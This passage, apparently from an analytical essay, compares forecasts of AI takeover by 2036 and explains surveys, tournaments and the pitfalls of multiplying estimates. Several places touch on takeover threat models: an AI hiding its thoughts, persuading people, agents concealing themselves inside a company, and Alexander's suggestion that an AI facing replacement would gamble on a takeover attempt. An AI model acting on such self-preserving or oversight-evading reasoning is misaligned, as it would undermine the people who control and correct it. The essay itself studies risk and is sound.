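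Turner's one in three can't be combined with Greenblatt's 25%, because dividing the first by the second gives a 133% chance of takeover. Turner must think a takeover would be much deadlier than Greenblatt does, or be counting other ways for AI to kill everyone. He also said the outcome "depends on what we do next" and asked companies to slow their largest training runs, so he doesn't treat the figure as fixed.

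Irving thinks a superintelligence would need four skills to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts from humans, and planning and coordination among agents. He thinks all four are very close to what companies already train for. None of them is physical, so an AI with these skills would still face the obstacles Steckler and Sotala described, unless it could persuade people to do the physical work for it. A good deal of Irving's 50% therefore depends on persuasion. He doesn't claim the number is precise. He wants to show that the basic disagreements about AI safety are still open, and he doubts that anyone will settle them in time.

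### What the surveys measure

The survey of AI safety leaders took place in February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security. Its organisers published answers from the 59 people who agreed to share them. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Nine people gave 70% or more.

The organisers asked about "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", without mentioning AI. One respondent thought full extinction was fairly hard to bring about and expected most of the risk to come from indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. A third didn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it. The median of 25% therefore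 combines answers from people who disagreed about which outcomes counted as well as how likely they were.

The 25% also can't be converted into a ten-year estimate. The respondents' median date for a 50% chance of AGI, which they took to mean AI that could automate more than 90% of the jobs of 2025, was 2033. That would leave only three years for a takeover before the end of 2036, and the organisers didn't ask how long after AGI a takeover would happen. The respondents also chose to work on such risks, so they probably worry about them more than other experts do.

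In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed a much broader group and received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. It asked about the probability of outcomes like extinction in four ways, and the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. The questions had either no deadline or a 100-year one. The survey also predates everything agents did in 2026, so it is useful mainly as history.

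The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is more recent and bears more directly on a software explosion, because its members gave separate answers for slow and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. Under that scenario, the median expert gave a major AI-related catastrophe a 1% chance by 2030 and a 5% chance by 2050. Interpolating linearly between those estimates gives about 2% by 2036.

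If half of humanity dies in the average takeover, as Greenblatt guesses, then more than a tenth must die in at least 44% of takeovers, or the average would be lower. Combined with Shlegeris's 35% chance of takeover, that implies at least a 15% chance of deaths on that scale, though some might come after 2036. The panel's 2% is far lower, even though it also covers people using AI to kill. Doubts about AI progress can't explain the difference, because the panel had to assume human-level AI by 2030. Shlegeris and the median expert must disagree about what such AI would do, or about how well people would contain it. The median expert on this panel therefore thinks a very deadly takeover by 2036 is unlikely even if AI progresses rapidly. However, the panel's figure does not count a takeover that leaves nearly everyone alive.

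Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports another survey of AI researchers, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The survey measures policy preferences. A researcher might want a slowdown because they think the chance of extinction is 50%, because they think it is 2%, or because they worry about jobs, so the result can't be used as a probability estimate.

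### How one reviewer reached 2.6%

The blogger who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book thinks five things could prevent a catastrophe, and gives a probability to each on the assumption that the others have failed:

- Companies never build superintelligent agents (10%).
- Ordinary training makes them safe enough by default (70%).
- Researchers solve alignment by better methods (70%).
- AI tries something terrible too early, and people shut it down (60%).
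- Even a superintelligence can't kill or disempower everyone (20%).

Catastrophe requires all five to fail:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%

The reviewer adds about 8% for people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, which is higher than the figure for misaligned AI.

Small changes to the probability of each step have large effects on the result. The reviewer notes that if each safeguard failed 80% of the time, the result would be 33%. Two of the safeguards also look less reliable than the reviewer thinks if the others have failed. If ordinary training didn't produce safe AI, then alignment has turned out to be hard, so a 70% chance of solving it anyway seems high. And people may not shut AI down after a near miss if a rival is close behind. With a 40% chance of solving alignment and a 30% chance of a shutdown, the result rises to 9%.

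The reviewer lists higher estimates from Toby Ord (about 10%), Carl Shulman (20%) and Lifland (around a third). The reviewer also endorses MacAskill's view that the risk from AI takeover is between 1% and 40%, a range that covers most of the takeover estimates in the table.

### Alexander's figures as a ten-year estimate

Alexander gives no probability for 2036, so the one calculated below is an inference from his other numbers.

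He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He also estimates the gap between AGI and the point of no return, when humans would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under 3 years, 50% under 10 and 75% under 50.

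Suppose that each date means the end of the year, that the probability spreads evenly between the points he gives, and that the length of the gap doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. If AGI comes at the end of 2030, for instance, 6 years remain before the end of 2036. The chance of a gap that short lies between his 25% for 3 years and his 50% for 10, at about 36%. Averaging over all the possible dates gives:

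| AGI arrives | Chance | Years left until the end of 2036 | Average chance that the gap is short enough | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 25% | 9 to 10.5 | ~48% | ~12% |
| 2028–2034 | 25% | 2 to 9 | ~34% | ~8% |
| 2035–2036 | ~5% | 0 to 2 | ~8% | ~0.4% |
| Total | | | | ~21% |

Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AIs past the point of no return will want to eliminate humanity:

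21% × 20% ≈ 4%

Assuming the gap is independent of the date probably makes this figure too low. Whatever brought AGI early, such as a software explosion, would probably also shorten the gap. If early dates always came with short gaps and late dates with long ones, the chance of passing the point of no return by 2036 would be about 36%, and the final figure about 7%. An early arrival would also leave less time for alignment research, so the 20% might be too low for the cases that count here. Alexander says this chance would be 50% if companies did only as much for safety as normal commercial incentives require.

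The 4% also leaves out takeovers by AIs that don't want to eliminate anyone. Alexander gives a 30% chance that, if humanity survives, something else permanently curtails its potential. That 30% includes AI acting for its own reasons, but also dictatorship, nuclear war and engineered disease. Counting all of it would raise the ten-year figure to about 9%, so his estimate for an AI takeover should lie between 4% and 9% on the original assumptions.

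Accounting for a possible pause would lower the 4% estimate. Alexander's dates assume no pause, but he gives a 40% chance that the United States and China agree to a well-designed one before the point of no return. That possibility doesn't lower his overall figure for doom much, partly because a pause might only postpone the danger. The 4% estimate only covers the period to 2036, however, so a delay past that year would lower it. If every such pause delayed the point of no return that long, the estimate would fall to 2.5%.

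Alexander worries mostly about what happens after the ten years. In the scenario he finds most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and the point of no return comes in the late 2030s or early 2040s. Alexander and Shlegeris might therefore differ less on whether AI will ever take over than they do in their ten-year figures.

### From success to attempt

An AI can take over by force only if it tries, so:

P(forcible takeover) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

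Dividing gives the chance of an attempt:

P(attempt) = P(forcible takeover) ÷ P(success, given an attempt)

If someone gives a forcible takeover a 10% chance and thinks an attempt would succeed half the time, that implies a 20% chance of an attempt. The table applies the same calculation to the figure derived from Alexander's numbers and to Shlegeris's estimate. It assumes that every takeover counted in those two figures is forcible.

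| Forcible takeover by 2036 | Attempts succeed 1 time in 4 | 1 time in 2 | 3 times in 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 16% | 8% | 5% |
| 10% | 40% | 20% | 13% |
| 35% | Impossible | 70% | 47% |

One entry is impossible because a person who gives takeover a 35% chance can't also think that an attempt would succeed only 25% of the time. Even if an attempt were certain, the chance of takeover would then be only 25%.

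The reviewer's five steps imply that an attempt is more likely than a takeover. The first three steps give an 8% chance that somebody builds a misaligned superintelligent agent. In 60% of those cases, the agent tries something terrible before it is strong enough to succeed, and people shut it down. That is about a 5% chance of a failed attempt. Adding the 2.6% chance that the agent wins brings the total for an attempt to roughly 7.5%, nearly three times the reviewer's figure for catastrophe.

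Dividing a takeover estimate by the odds of success overstates the chance of an attempt if part of the estimate comes from a gradual transfer of power. Suppose 10 percentage points of a 35% estimate came from such a transfer. Only the other 25 points would require an attempt, so at even odds of success the chance of an attempt would be 50%, not 70%. The same applies to any part of an estimate that comes from people using AI to seize power for themselves.

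Another error is to divide the chance of takeover by the success rate of a single attempt when AIs might make several. Suppose AIs either never try or try up to three times, stopping if they succeed, and each try independently has a 20% chance of success. If they try at all, they succeed 49% of the time, so a 10% chance of takeover implies about a 20% chance that any attempt happens. Dividing by 20% instead gives 0.5, which is the expected number of attempts, not the probability of at least one. The correct divisor is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, given that there is at least one.

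An attempt can also begin before the ten-year deadline and succeed after it. For example, a group of agents could hide inside an AI company in 2035, as Cotra fears, and gain control of the world in 2038. Dividing a ten-year takeover estimate by the chance of success would leave out that attempt. This matters most for forecasters like Alexander, who expect the greatest danger shortly after 2036.

The chance of an attempt and the chance that it succeeds also depend on which attempts count. Including ChaosGPT means putting the chance of an attempt at 100% and the chance of success per attempt close to zero. Someone who counts only attempts by takeover-capable AI might reasonably put the chance of success above one half, which would make the chance of an attempt less than twice the chance of a takeover.

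Two published estimates are loosely relevant to takeover attempts that fail in public. Alexander gives a 50% chance of a "warning shot" before the point of no return, meaning an AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens people as much as the attacks of 11 September 2001 did, partly because he thinks an AI that expects to be replaced should gamble on a small chance of success. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 62% chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2035, which implies about 31% by 2035. Both estimates include accidents, and the institute's panel most often expected such harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, so only a fraction of these events can be takeover attempts. Neither estimate would include an attempt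 that a company's security staff stopped within an hour.

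## How the probabilities are made and disputed

Forecasters can't check estimates like Shlegeris's 35% or the book reviewer's 2.6% against past AI takeovers, so they have to arrive at their numbers in other ways.

### Where the numbers come from

A forecaster can split the event into steps, estimate the chance of each step given the ones before it, and multiply. Carlsmith did this in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which covered the period to 2070. The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI risk?*, list his first four steps:

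1. It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced AI that can plan and understands its strategic position (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build and use it (80%).
3. Building such AI so that it never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder than building AI that does, but looks attractive enough to use anyway (40%).
4. Some of the AI in use then seeks power in ways that do great harm, for example over $1 trillion of damage (65%).

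0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 ≈ 14%

Carlsmith's remaining steps, on whether the AI would disempower humanity and whether that would be an existential catastrophe, lower the probability to about 5%. None of his steps requires a software explosion. His 14% is about the closest published figure to the chance of a takeover attempt, although an AI could do a trillion dollars of damage without trying to control the world.

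Other forecasters start from a reference class, a set of past events that AI resembles. They work out how often those events ended badly, then adjust for the ways AI differs. Zachary Freitas-Groff took this approach to AI catastrophe and takeover in a 2023 essay. The result depends heavily on the class chosen. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2023 study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, found that people worried about AI tended to start from the arrival of humans, which drove large mammals extinct on most continents, while skeptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. AI fits both classes to some extent, and counting past events can't show which fits better.

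Simulation models calculate how AI progress would unfold under stated assumptions. The AI Futures Project maintains the AI Futures Model, which simulates many possible futures with different inputs and counts how many reach a milestone by each date. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains a simpler version that uses only three numbers to predict when an automated coder will arrive. An automated coder is AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

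The simple version starts with how much AI speeds up programmers. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's median estimate was a 2-fold speed-up, or a gain of 1 over working without AI. He thought this gain was doubling every 5 months and would reach 19 (a 20-fold speed-up) when the automated coder arrived. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. The other rows of the table each change one input.

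| Speed-up in August 2026 | Time for the gain to double | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 4 times (the average in an Anthropic staff survey) | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.04 times (roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound) | 5 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2 times | 3.5 months | November 2027 |

The calculation is simple, but uncertainty about how much AI helps programmers today is enough to move the date by more than two years. The model also only forecasts AI milestones, so anyone using it to forecast a takeover still has to judge what goals the AI would have and whether it could take over.

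Small differences in a survey question can change what the answers mean. Some questions ask people to predict what a panel will think instead of what will happen, since no one can wait until 2100 for a result. For example, the question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) was whether most of the institute's own panel would agree before 2100 that human-level AI exists. The institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP*, its first report on that panel, because of an error over this kind of question, according to a comment under the report.

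Most of the well-known figures are judgements: someone weighs everything they know and names a number. In his introduction to the conversation between Erdil and Kokotajlo, Patel wrote that the two agreed their probabilities of an explosion were not hugely different. He reads such figures as betting odds, not as the output of a deep model, so someone at 20% would want odds of 4 to 1 before betting on an explosion, and someone just above 50% would accept even money. The figures are also imprecise. Patel reported Erdil's probability of an explosion before 2029 as about 20%, while Erdil said 10–20% over the next three years, which run to late 2029.

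### What goes wrong when people multiply steps

Multiplying even quite likely steps soon gives a low number. If a takeover needs five things to happen and each has an 80% chance, then:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33%

Few people can tell their own 80% from their 90%, but over five steps the difference is large.

| Chance of each step | Chance that all five happen |
|---|---|
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
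| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |

The number of steps depends partly on how someone writes the argument down. Five steps at 80% each give a total of 33%, while ten would give 11%. But if the ten steps came from splitting each of the original five in two, each half should get about 89%, and the total should stay at 33%. Someone who keeps assigning 80% to each step out of habit lowers the total without any new evidence.

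The method can exaggerate risk as easily as it can understate it. Someone could list five things that must go right for humanity to stay in control, give each an 80% chance, multiply them, and conclude that there is a 67% chance of losing control.

Steps that tend to succeed or fail together cause a further error. Suppose there is an even chance that alignment is hard or easy. If it is hard, each of the five steps towards takeover has a 95% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 65% chance. Every step then has an 80% chance on average, but the chance of all five is:

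½ × 0.95⁵ + ½ × 0.65⁵ ≈ 44%

The total rises from 33% to 44% because each step that happens is a sign that alignment is hard, which makes the next step more likely. The correct chances, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened, would be 80%, 83%, 85%, 88% and 90%. Carlsmith's method allows for this because he asks about each step given the earlier ones. But it relies on the forecaster to imagine that the first four steps have happened and adjust their estimate for the fifth by the right amount.

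A single chain also covers only one way for the event to happen. Steckler's three ways around the world's armies were one example, and the software explosion is another. A forecaster who believes that a fast takeover requires an explosion may include it as a step without arguing for it, which gives every other route to dangerous AI a probability of zero.

In an invented example, a software intelligence explosion has a 40% chance of happening by 2036 and, if it happens, a 90% chance of producing takeover-capable AI by then. That AI has a 30% chance of attempting a takeover, and an attempt has a 60% chance of succeeding. If there is no explosion, ordinary progress still has a 35% chance of producing takeover-capable AI by 2036.

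| | Explosion required | Both routes counted |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover-capable AI by 2036 | 40% × 90% = 36% | 36% + (60% × 35%) = 57% |
| It attempts a takeover | 11% | 17% |
| The attempt succeeds | 6% | 10% |

In this example, assuming that a takeover requires an explosion leaves out more than a third of the risk. It would leave out less if AI that arrived by the ordinary route had a smaller lead over humans and succeeded less often. If such AI succeeded only 40% of the time, the total risk would be 9%.

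Leaving out the explosion and multiplying the remaining steps would also be wrong, because that treats the explosion as certain. The result would be 90% × 30% × 60%, or 16%.

### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which tested whether forecasters who disagree this much would move closer together if they had time to compare their reasons. From June to October, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, generalists with excellent records on shorter-range questions, made predictions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They worked in teams and revised their forecasts over four stages, and the institute gave prizes for well-argued reasons.

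The institute could not wait until 2100 to score forecasts for that year, so it also asked participants to predict the other forecasters' answers and rewarded those who came closest. The table gives the median forecasts. A catastrophe means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
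|---|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| A catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

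Those who best predicted the other forecasters' answers were less worried about AI. Among the five experts who scored in the top fifth, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.24%. The superforecasters did better mainly because they were good at predicting one another. The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar point out that superforecasters are a small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. These results would support the skeptics only if skill at predicting other people's forecasts carried over to predicting events.

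Different expectations about when powerful AI would arrive explain only some of the gap. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, which still left a sixfold difference.

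### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried people

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the skeptics had never properly heard the case for worrying. In April and May 2023 the institute therefore ran a smaller project, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute chose 11 skeptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The other 11 participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the institute expected to put the probability of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of this second group.

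The skeptics read Karnofsky's essays and other background material, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but little of that drop was due to the arguments. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of them went from 60% to 30%.

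Both groups could summarise the opposing case well, so misunderstanding didn't cause the disagreement. They also agreed that powerful AI was probably coming. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. When asked about the death of over 60% of humanity instead of existential catastrophe, the skeptics gave a median of 1% and the worried group 32%, so the skeptics weren't just assuming that a few people would survive in remote places.

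The two groups differed most about timing. The institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future, and the median answers were 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the skeptics. The groups gave fairly similar chances that AI would cause a very bad outcome, such as extinction or a collapse in wellbeing, within the next thousand years: 40% for the worried group and 30% for the skeptics. A person could therefore agree with the skeptics about the next decade and still think AI very dangerous in the long run.

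The participants also proposed about 250 events before 2030 that might narrow the disagreement between the groups. One of the best ideas was to ask whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Rosenberg and colleagues found that skeptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps but said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds. The worried participants cared more about progress in alignment research, so a discovery that changed one group's views would often not change the other's.

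The tournament was followed by a 2025 check of its short-range forecasts and a regular panel survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. One round of the survey, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, covers the possibility that AI-driven research will make AI's abilities explode. In another, in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters updated their summer 2025 ratings of how important a technology AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale that puts electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them.

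By mid-2026 the superforecasters on this panel were sometimes more pessimistic than the experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, while the experts gave 62%. Harm on that scale is very far from extinction. The panel also isn't a rerun of the 2023 project, so it can't show whether the original 22 people would agree more closely today.

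### Who has been right so far

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes are now known. The forecasters badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and the experts 8.6%. On three other tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the superforecasters had given the actual results probabilities between 7% and 20%, and the experts between 21% and 44%.

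This makes the experts look better on AI, but they were worse on climate technology. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The two groups were about equally accurate over all the questions. The typical individual did no better than a forecast of no change or one that extended the current trend. The groups' median forecasts were considerably more accurate than their members' individual ones, which is a reason to prefer a survey's median to any one famous person's estimate.

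Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI on some measures. In April 2026 the institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. METR measured Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes while the institute was still collecting answers.

The AI Futures Project has made some predictions that were too high and others that were too low. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, coding becomes fully automated early in 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. The project had expected AI to score 85% on a test of fixing real software bugs by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual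 revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and most of the project's qualitative predictions were on pace.

They graded their own predictions, and the result depends on how they average. Averaging by category put actual progress at 58–66% of the scenario's speed, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In July 2026 they raised the 65% figure to about 75% after seeing later data, and in August they estimated 70–90%. Even at 58%, the lowest of these figures, the scenario was too fast but not wildly so.

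Their dates have changed much more than their marks. At the start of 2026, both men expected an automated coder well after 2027, the date in their scenario. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved the dates earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and did so again in August.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
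| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In November both said that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Three months earlier, Lifland had given a 10% chance that an automated coder, an easier milestone, would arrive by June 2027.

A median that moves by years within months is a poor basis for firm plans, even though good forecasters should update on new evidence. Lifland's November forecast could move back as quickly as it came forward, especially because it relies so much on a single METR report about Anthropic. He was also very uncertain in August, when he gave an 80% chance that the automated coder would arrive between June 2027 and October 2070.

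### From capabilities to takeover

These records concern what AI can do, but a takeover also depends on what goals AI would have and how people would respond. The Forecasting Research Institute found essentially no link between how accurately forecasters answered the tournament's short-range questions and how worried they were about long-range risk.

Anyone who thought takeover unlikely only because powerful AI was far away should still revise their forecast if they were wrong about AI progress, because they have lost part of their reason. But when the tournament's superforecasters had to assume that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070, they raised their chance of extinction to only 1%. By their own reckoning, then, correcting their mistake about the speed of AI would still leave them far below the experts. The rest of the disagreement is about what happens after powerful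 AI exists, and an Olympiad medal is little evidence about that.

Experts on the institute's current panel also expect such AI later than the AI Futures Project does. The median expert gives an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly mental occupation at a reasonable cost. Assuming that happens, the same expert gives a 25% chance that it happens by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about 20% by 2039, three years after the deadline for the takeover question. The panel's predecessors often underestimated AI, so 20% may well be too low.

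Erdil's and Kokotajlo's conflicting forecasts can be checked sooner, but one result won't show who is the better forecaster. Suppose Erdil gives a 15% chance of an explosion by late 2029, Kokotajlo gives 55%, and an observer trusts both equally today. If no explosion happens, the observer should be about 65% confident that Erdil's judgement was better, because he gave that outcome 85% and Kokotajlo gave it 45%. If one does happen, the observer should be about 79% confident that Kokotajlo's was better. Either result would be useful evidence about explosions, but not about whether the resulting AI would try to seize control.

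### Rough guesses inside precise models

A reader of Forethought's paper on the size of a software explosion objected that its mathematics made guesses look more reliable than they were. The paper had about 40 pages, an economic growth model and thousands of simulated outcomes. But its range for how far AI could surpass the human brain's efficiency at learning came from a list of possible improvements whose sizes were largely guesses. For instance, the paper put the gain from better learning algorithms at 3 to 30 times, and the reader asked why it couldn't be 300 times or 3 million. Other inputs came from asking five employees of AI companies. The reader feared that busy people would see the headline percentages and assume they rested on solid evidence.

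Davidson answered that the model itself was four lines of code, and that the paper was long because he and Houlden had tried to estimate each input from several angles. He said that writing the assumptions down exactly let other people change them and see how the results changed, and that leaving out the simulations would have made the forecast worse and harder to check. He also pointed to the paper's warnings and its heavily rounded results.

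He also conceded that the guesses about the ceiling should have a much wider range, which would make very large explosions more likely. He removed the word "exactly" from a statement that the paper showed exactly how big an explosion would be, and added further warnings. An earlier draft had contained more warnings, but reviewers had found them excessive.

Davidson is right that a formula adds no uncertainty. Someone who says 20% from instinct relies on the same unknown ceiling without writing it down. The critic is right about how readers will interpret the result. A simulation can show what follows from a guess and how much the answer changes if the guess is wrong, but running it ten thousand times doesn't improve the guess. For example, Kokotajlo had assumed that an automated coder would need to handle tasks that take a person three years. In the AI Futures team's April 2026 revision,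 he cut this to one year because Anthropic's latest model had impressed him. The change may have been sensible, but the date the forecasting model then produced reflected his personal judgement.

Estimates based only on judgement can also seem more authoritative than they are. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026), who builds AI infrastructure, objected to Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction. Gold argued that journalists and the public take a number from the head of alignment science at Anthropic for an expert estimate. Yet no one has ever observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. The week before Gold's article, Axios had described an online panic among people who had just discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss such odds.

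Gold's point about expertise is fair, and the tournament's results support it, since neither experts nor superforecasters have shown that they can predict such things. But if Hubinger had said only that the risk was "serious", some readers would have heard 1% and others 50%. A number at least lets people see that he and the reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book disagree. It would mislead fewer people if the person giving it also explained how they reached it and said, as Christiano did in 2023, how much it might change from day to day.

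### Gowers's attempt to form a view

Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in mathematics in 1998, came to the subject as an outsider in 2026. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won the same medal and was leaving mathematics for AI safety, asked Gowers to advise a new institute. Gowers had until then worried more about climate change. He writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he agreed because he didn't know how worried he ought to be.

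He thinks of the debate as having layers. The bottom layer holds the objections people think of when they first hear of the risk, the next holds the standard replies, the next the replies to those, and so on. In early 2025, his main objection was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. He now puts his old arguments in the bottom layer. He doesn't claim to have reached the top layer, and says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position.

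A reader who can't judge the probabilities can still check whether the reason behind a low or high number has a well-known rebuttal that the forecaster hasn't addressed. Forecasters may still disagree after considering the rebuttals, though. The skeptics of 2023 learned them well enough to summarise them and still ended at 0.12%.

Gowers also discloses a motive that most forecasters leave out. He had avoided reading about the risk partly because he feared it would create duties he didn't want. He asks whether he could face his small grandson without making a big effort to reduce the risk, if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years. Such reluctance would push an estimate down. People who have built their careers on AI risk may be inclined to estimate higher.

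He points out that a very small change in the risk would matter. Cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives on average, whether the risk starts at 1% or 30%. One of the skeptics in the 2023 project similarly thought that a 1% chance that 60% of humanity will die warrants the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both are far too high.
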